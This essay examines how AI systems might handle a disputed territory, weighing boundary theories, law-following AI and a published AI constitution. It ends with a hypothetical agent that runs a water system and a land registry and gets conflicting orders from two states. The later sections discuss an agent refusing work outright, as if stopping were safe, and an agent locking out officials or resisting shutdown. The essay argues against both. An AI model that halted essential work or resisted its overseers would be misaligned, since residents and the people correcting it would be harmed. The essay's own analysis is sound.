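"Mut" stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much the outside world helps to predict what a system does next, for someone who already knows everything about its inside, its actions and what it has sensed. (Critch also allows other ways of combining the moments, such as taking the largest leak.)

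In a simple example, a water office opens or closes a valve each day according to its staff's plans and the messages in its inbox. Anyone who knew the plans and messages could predict the valve's position, so infiltration is zero. If a hacker takes over the valve and sets it each day by tossing a coin, the plans and messages no longer help predict its position, but the coin fully determines it, so infiltration is one bit a day. A minister who persuades the staff by letter to close the valve causes no infiltration, because the letter came through the inbox.

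A living system in Critch's sense has a blanket, and its inside and boundary make decisions that keep the system going. A government that guards its border, collects taxes and pays its police seems to qualify.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system could find people's Markov blankets by causal discovery, inferring from data what influences what. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski questioned whether this could work, using an argument due to Sam Eisenstat. A blanket in a causal model is a fixed set of variables, but an animal moves in response to what it sees, so no fixed region of space and time contains all of the animal and nothing else. A model could avoid this by having a variable that stands for the animal wherever it goes, but the modeller would have to identify the animal first, so the blanket wouldn't be needed to find it.

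A commenter replied that a Markov blanket needn't be a fixed part of the causal model, and could be any variable that makes the inside independent of the outside once its value is known. Demski took this to allow variables such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted that this avoids the original argument, but thought it might lose the connection to causation that made blankets useful for separating senses from actions.

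The same difficulty affects governments. Front lines move, ministries relocate, and a government in exile may have staff in six countries. Software that tracks "the government of the territory" would need a variable with that label, and whoever attached the label to A or B would have decided in advance which one is the government. In a related criticism, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* finds that people writing in the scientific literature confuse Markov blankets as a tool for making inferences with Markov blankets as the physical boundary of an agent.

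### Does a located boundary favour the possessor?

Suppose that causal discovery works well enough to find governments. In the disputed territory, B's customs officers decide which lorries come in, and B's police answer to B's ministry. An order from A's capital changes nothing there unless B allows it. The argument that an AI system would side with B goes roughly like this:

1. The system locates boundaries from the present causal structure.
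2. Who controls a place is part of that structure.
3. Who is entitled to a place depends on past events and on the rules for judging them, which can differ while the present structure stays the same.
4. So the system finds the controller's boundary, whether or not the controller is entitled to the place.
5. So a rule that protects the boundaries the system finds will protect the possessor against its rivals.

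The first step comes from the proposal to use causal discovery. I inferred the other four, and neither Critch nor davidad argues for them.

We can test the third step by imagining two territories with the same checkpoints, tax offices and pipes. In one, B bought the land from A by treaty, and in the other, B took it by invasion. The territories differ in some details, since one has a treaty in its archive and many people in the other remember the invasion. But these differences don't change who decides whether a lorry gets through, so software that looks for the border would draw it in the same place in both.

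The fourth step is weaker than it looks because "present" is vague. Infiltration is an average over a period that somebody has to choose. Software that studies the last twelve years will find B's boundary. If it studies the 106 years since 1920, it will find that A's administration separated the territory from the outside for 94 of them. Choosing the period therefore has much the same effect as choosing how many years of possession create a title. The software may also find several boundaries at once, including those of People C's village councils and of a million individual residents.

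The fifth step depends on when the system starts work. Thirteen years ago, it would have treated an invasion by B as an intrusion on A, but today it would treat A's attempt to return as an intrusion on B. A boundary constraint that was already in force everywhere might discourage invasions, unlike a rule that rewards whoever wins them. But a company that introduces the constraint today also protects the results of every invasion that has already succeeded.

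davidad's account of what counts as a violation makes this problem worse. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad explains that an action "pierces" a boundary if it makes a simple model of that boundary predict less well than it otherwise would have. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably pierces the boundary, because the model expects people to be able to walk out into the street. But if the person is already in effect a prisoner, more concrete adds no further error. Withholding a cure from a dying person is not a violation at all, because an omission changes nothing compared with what would have happened anyway.

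davidad was discussing one person in one house. If the same test applied to the territory, B's guards would commit no new violation when they turned away a displaced family they had been turning away for twelve years. The test measures harm from today's baseline, and B is the claimant that benefits from that baseline.

### Consent, and people before states

A defender of the plan can reply that davidad never meant boundaries to be purely causal. The stated goal is to formalise injunctions against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy, and perhaps also against excluding them from cooperation. Causal discovery might locate a person, but the reason to leave that person alone is moral. davidad also expects humans to help build the system's picture of the world, so someone could tell the system that B's border is disputed.

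This answers the argument by giving up its first step. Whoever builds the picture then has to decide what a disputed border means in practice, and the system will be only as neutral as they are. According to a comment on the dialogue with davidad, bodily boundaries may be fairly obvious, but people would similarly have to choose the boundaries of property and of self-governing communities, which vary with culture and local law. The comment suggests building systems to match the boundaries the law already protects. That works for an ordinary garden fence but not for a disputed border, because A's law and B's law protect different borders.

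Critch and davidad both allow boundaries to be crossed with consent. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, and says that neither violates the other's boundary if each opens through its own decision process. davidad's example is a patient who lets a surgeon remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery, so the theory needs a protocol for giving permission.

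Everyone knows whose permission is needed to treat a patient. But if an aid agency asks an AI system to send lorries into the territory, it is unclear whose permission counts. B's government can open the border, A's government says that only it may do so, and the residents disagree with each other. Adding consent to the theory therefore brings back the problem of deciding who the people are. If the system accepts permission from whoever controls the border, B can also legalise almost anything.

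The better reply is to protect persons before states. A and B disagree about the territory's border but not about the boundaries of its residents' bodies. An AI system could refuse to kill, poison or imprison any resident, and it wouldn't need to decide who governs them first. This rule treats A's and B's supporters alike, and its justification doesn't assume that anyone has a rightful claim to govern. It also serves most of the purpose of davidad's plan, since a catastrophe that kills everyone would violate every person's bodily boundaries.

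However, the rule covers only some of what governments do. When B's police arrest a burglar, they cross a personal boundary, and whether they may do so depends partly on whether they are really the police. Disputes over houses are even harder. Suppose a displaced family holds the deed to a house where one of B's settlers has lived for twelve years. Each can call the other the intruder. We can't apply Critch's example of a fence around a family's yard until we decide which family the yard belongs to.

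Commenters also pointed out that respecting boundaries can be wrong. One imagined an AI that ran the whole economy until people had forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stopped. Everyone would starve, even though the AI had never crossed a boundary. A system that runs a city's pumps could do similar harm on a smaller scale by stopping.

### Following the law, but whose?

If boundaries depend on law, developers could build AI systems to follow the law directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes uses, especially in government. Such a system would serve the person or organisation it works for but refuse illegal orders, as a loyal employee should. It would read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so programmers wouldn't have to translate them into code.

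They argue that the law is a more legitimate guide than values a company chooses. People broadly agree on where to find the law, even when they disagree about what it says, and courts can settle those disagreements, whereas ethics has no courts. They add that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but that "in a republic" no other single source of values has more.

The system still has to decide what the law requires in a doubtful case. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would decide, since courts already have the authority to settle such questions. The prediction must leave out certain facts, such as whether the system could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade a president to pardon it, because these don't make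 an act legal. American federal courts make similar predictions when they have to guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law, and they couldn't properly base the guess on a judge's corruption.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that the method is limited because many rules binding a government never come before a court. In the invented dispute, the difficulty is having too many courts. An AI agent might be 99% sure that A's supreme court would uphold A's authority over the territory, and just as sure that B's supreme court would uphold B's. Both predictions could be correct. The method provides no way to choose between them, because an agent must already know which courts are its own before it can apply the method.

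Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, discuss how a system might work out which country's law applies. They list several options, and point out that someone also has to settle who may choose between them, whether legislators, courts, developers or users. Applied to the territory, their options give these answers:

| What determines the law | Result for the territory |
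|---|---|
| Where the system operates | In the territory, so A's law or B's |
| Where its servers are | The host country's law, until somebody moves the servers |
| Where the developer is | Perhaps a third country's law |
| Where the user is | B's law, if B's officials give the instructions |
| Where the affected people are | Mostly in the territory, but 400,000 displaced people live elsewhere |

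Kolt and colleagues suggest that real-time location data could help. It would in Lisbon, but in the disputed territory it would establish exactly where the system was without settling whose law applied there.

A developer in a third country could consider how its own courts would rule. Those courts may follow their government's position, as the English courts did when two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank claimed its gold. The AI system would then apply that government's view of the dispute, and the developer would be presenting this as obedience to the law.

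Relying on courts also gives each state a reason to try to control them. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a single American judge might change how every law-following AI system behaves, and suggest sending such cases to three judges chosen at random from around the country. Suppose A and B drew three judges from a joint pool of 60, with 30 from each state. Each state would have an even chance of supplying the majority. But if B appointed another 30 judges, A's chance would fall to about 26%. Random selection protects well against one eccentric judge, but only if the two states first agree on who belongs in the pool.

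The system could also stay out of the dispute. *AI 2027*, a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues quote in a footnote, suggests that military AI systems facing a real constitutional crisis could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. The great advantage of the second option is that an army of robots that stands down can't carry out a coup. But standing down leaves the decision to whichever human soldiers have the weapons, and they may not be divided equally between the rival claimants.

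The law is more useful when A and B would both regard an order as illegal. Both states probably prohibit murder, fraud and forging deeds, so an AI agent can refuse to do these things without choosing between A and B. It can also do whatever both legal systems allow. Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" to mean building AI to follow law and legal methods, and they describe it as a "lower bound" on good behaviour. In a disputed territory, the overlap between the claimants' laws can serve as that lower bound.

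### A company's questions about legitimacy

Anthropic, an AI company, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that asks them to judge legitimacy more directly. It tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and gives three main questions for recognising when someone is doing so:

- **Process:** is the person gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud, coercion or getting round legal limits?
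- **Accountability:** do courts, elections, a free press or other checks still restrain the power?
- **Transparency:** is the person acting openly, or relying on concealment?

The model should also consider how much power is at stake and whether the damage could be undone.

The questions about process, accountability and transparency are sensible when a general wants help planning a coup, but less useful when an invasion succeeded twelve years ago. Suppose B took the territory by force but now holds fair elections there, while A's own generals have cancelled theirs. B's invasion counts against it on process, and A's cancelled elections count against it on accountability. B also does quite well on transparency, because it invaded openly. The constitution leaves the weighing to the model's judgement, so a mixed case is about as hard to decide as it was for Hume.

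The obvious criticism is that a company wrote the questions. Kolt and colleagues complain that the principles for AI systems, including company constitutions, are often chosen opaquely and with too little public input or scrutiny. They note that the original version of Claude's constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and said little about what to do when its principles conflicted. They think the revised version tries to fix that omission. O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about any company's values, and recall the anger in 2024 when Google's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

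I think this criticism is right about the need for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the law of the company's home country would be a fairer guide abroad. The residents of the territory elected neither Anthropic's managers nor the United States Congress, and an argument from democratic lawmaking supports a law's authority over the people who could take part in making it. The more modest case for a published constitution is that A and B can both read it before they let the model run anything, and can object to a particular question. But they have no right to an answer, and the company can change the text without asking them.

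### Contrary orders to one AI agent

In the invented dispute, an AI agent runs the territory's water system and keeps its land registry. Both belong to a public authority that A founded before the seizure. B's officials now work in its offices, and each state claims to own the authority. The agent's instructions require it to obey "the government of the territory" but don't define that phrase.

A drought has cut the supply to 90 million litres a day for a million residents. The 250,000 who arrived after the seizure live in separate settlements with their own water main. On the same morning, B orders the agent to give these newcomers 150 litres each, and A orders it to cut them off. The daily supply per person would be:

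| Instruction | Newcomers | Long-standing residents |
|---|---:|---:|
| B's order | 150 litres | 70 litres |
| A's order | 0 litres | 120 litres |
| Equal shares | 90 litres | 90 litres |

The orders about land differ just as much. B wants the agent to transfer 12,000 houses from displaced families to the people now living in them, while A wants it to cancel all 60,000 transfers registered since the seizure.

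#### Obeying the controller

The agent could obey whoever controls the offices, which at present means B. Its choice is easy to predict while B's hold is secure. During a fight for the building, however, control may mean having the passwords, which would give both sides a good reason to steal them.

The water order can be changed the next day, though people will already have gone without water. The transfers are harder to undo, because new owners sell. If the new owners sold a tenth of the houses they still held each year, about 3,250 of the 12,000 would have been resold after three years, often to buyers who knew nothing of the dispute. Returning those houses would mean evicting people who had paid for them in good faith.

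Displaced families could challenge the transfers only before B's judges. Anyone thinking of seizing another territory would also learn that they would gain control of its registry and could use it to reward supporters with houses.

#### Following the recognised government

If the agent follows majority recognition, it obeys A, which 110 states recognise. B then gains no formal authority by seizing the offices. But A has ordered the agent to leave 250,000 people without water, including children born there since the seizure. Recognition is a reason to let A represent the territory abroad, but it's hard to see how it could be a reason to deprive those people of water. Claude's constitution absolutely forbids helping to attack water systems, whoever asks.

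The policy is also less predictable than it seems. The developer's own country may be one of the 68 that take no position, and a change of government abroad could change whom it recognises. Residents who object could complain to A's courts, but they may have no lawyer there, and B would probably not let them go. In practice, B would disconnect the agent and run the pumps by hand, leaving residents back under the first policy with a less reliable water supply.

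Both policies also leave out People C, whose ancestors may have owned some of the registered land before either state kept a registry.

#### Refusing both

Refusing can mean rejecting the two orders or stopping work altogether. A chatbot that declines to say who owns the territory doesn't have to draw this distinction, but an agent that runs pumps does. If the system stored 135 million litres of treated water and the agent stopped work, the taps would run dry in a day and a half.

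Stopping altogether is easy to predict, but the results may be impossible to reverse. It favours whichever side can bring in water first, which is probably B, since A would have to get its tankers past B's border guards. It also lets either state punish the residents, because a single contrary order would shut off the supply. Anyone who wanted to appeal could challenge only the agent's absence. davidad's remark that clean water needs a goal of its own applies here, because an agent with only a list of boundaries not to cross might treat stopping as safe.

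#### A limited mode

The agent could instead reject both orders and keep doing the part of its job that doesn't depend on who governs. Its developers would publish rules like these before any dispute began:

1. Keep treating and pumping the water, and divide it equally among the people who are there. Accept repairs from either state's crews if they don't change who gets water.
2. Make no entry in the registry that only one state's law permits. Record both governments' orders, with the time and the sender, and attach a note of the dispute to every affected house.
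3. Enter a sale or inheritance that both states' laws permit, but mark it as provisional.
4. Tell both governments and the public what has happened, and send the dispute to five named people. A, B and C choose one each, and the other two are a water engineer and a land lawyer from elsewhere. Any decision needs four votes.
5. If someone switches the agent off, don't resist. Leave the pump settings and a full copy of the registry where people can use them.

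The first rule puts residents' needs before the states' claims. It doesn't depend on whether the newcomers were entitled to come, because they need water either way. A can fairly object that equal shares make the settlements easier to live in, and B can object that its government no longer decides how to share out water in a drought. Equal shares therefore affect the two claims to authority unequally. But they treat the residents equally, and that kind of neutrality is more important when people need water to drink.

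The registry rules hold property in a sort of custody, which has some of the usual drawbacks. An old woman may be unable to sell her flat because A and B disagree about a transfer made in the year after the seizure. The freeze also favours B on balance, because the settlers stay in the 12,000 houses while the displaced families stay out. But it favours B less than obeying B would, because the families' names remain in the register and nobody can sell their houses.

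Because a decision needs four votes, neither state's nominee can block one alone, although any two members can. That gives the three claimants some protection from the two outsiders, but makes deadlock quite likely. The method also depends on B letting the members in. Someone also has to choose the engineer and the lawyer, which is the problem Germany had with the commission in Schleswig. Naming people in advance at least avoids leaving the choice until one state has an army in the registry.

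The rule against resisting is necessary for a different reason. An agent that locked out B's officials to protect the water supply would itself control part of the territory, and its developer would in effect have become another claimant. B can still switch the agent off and carry out its own orders by hand. The limited mode can't prevent that, but it makes B responsible for what happens next and leaves a copy of the registry as it was before B changed it.

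This table compares the four policies, taking refusal to mean stopping work:

| Policy | Whom it favours | Can people reverse it? | Reward for seizing control | Predictability | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the controller | B | Water shares yes, transfers less each year | High | Good until control is in doubt | Only before B's courts |
| Follow the recognised government | A | Water shares yes, cancelled titles with difficulty | Low, unless B disconnects the agent | Depends on politics abroad | Mainly before A's courts |
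| Refuse both | Probably B | Not for people who fall ill | Fairly high, because residents need a new supplier | Good | None |
| Limited mode | B somewhat, because the settlers stay | Mostly | Lower, because the offices don't bring the registry | Good for water, less good for unusual sales | Public record and a panel |

The limited mode seems clearly better than the others for the first few weeks, because it prevents the worst harm to residents and leaves most other choices open. Its advantage shrinks as the dispute goes on. A family that can't sell a house for a month is inconvenienced, but after ten years its members may have died without getting it back. The developers could require the panel to review every frozen house once a year, and let it order rent to be paid to the displaced owners in the meantime. But they can't make a court disregard the ten years. If the court accepts long possession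 as title, the settlers may own the houses by then, even though the agent never transferred one.
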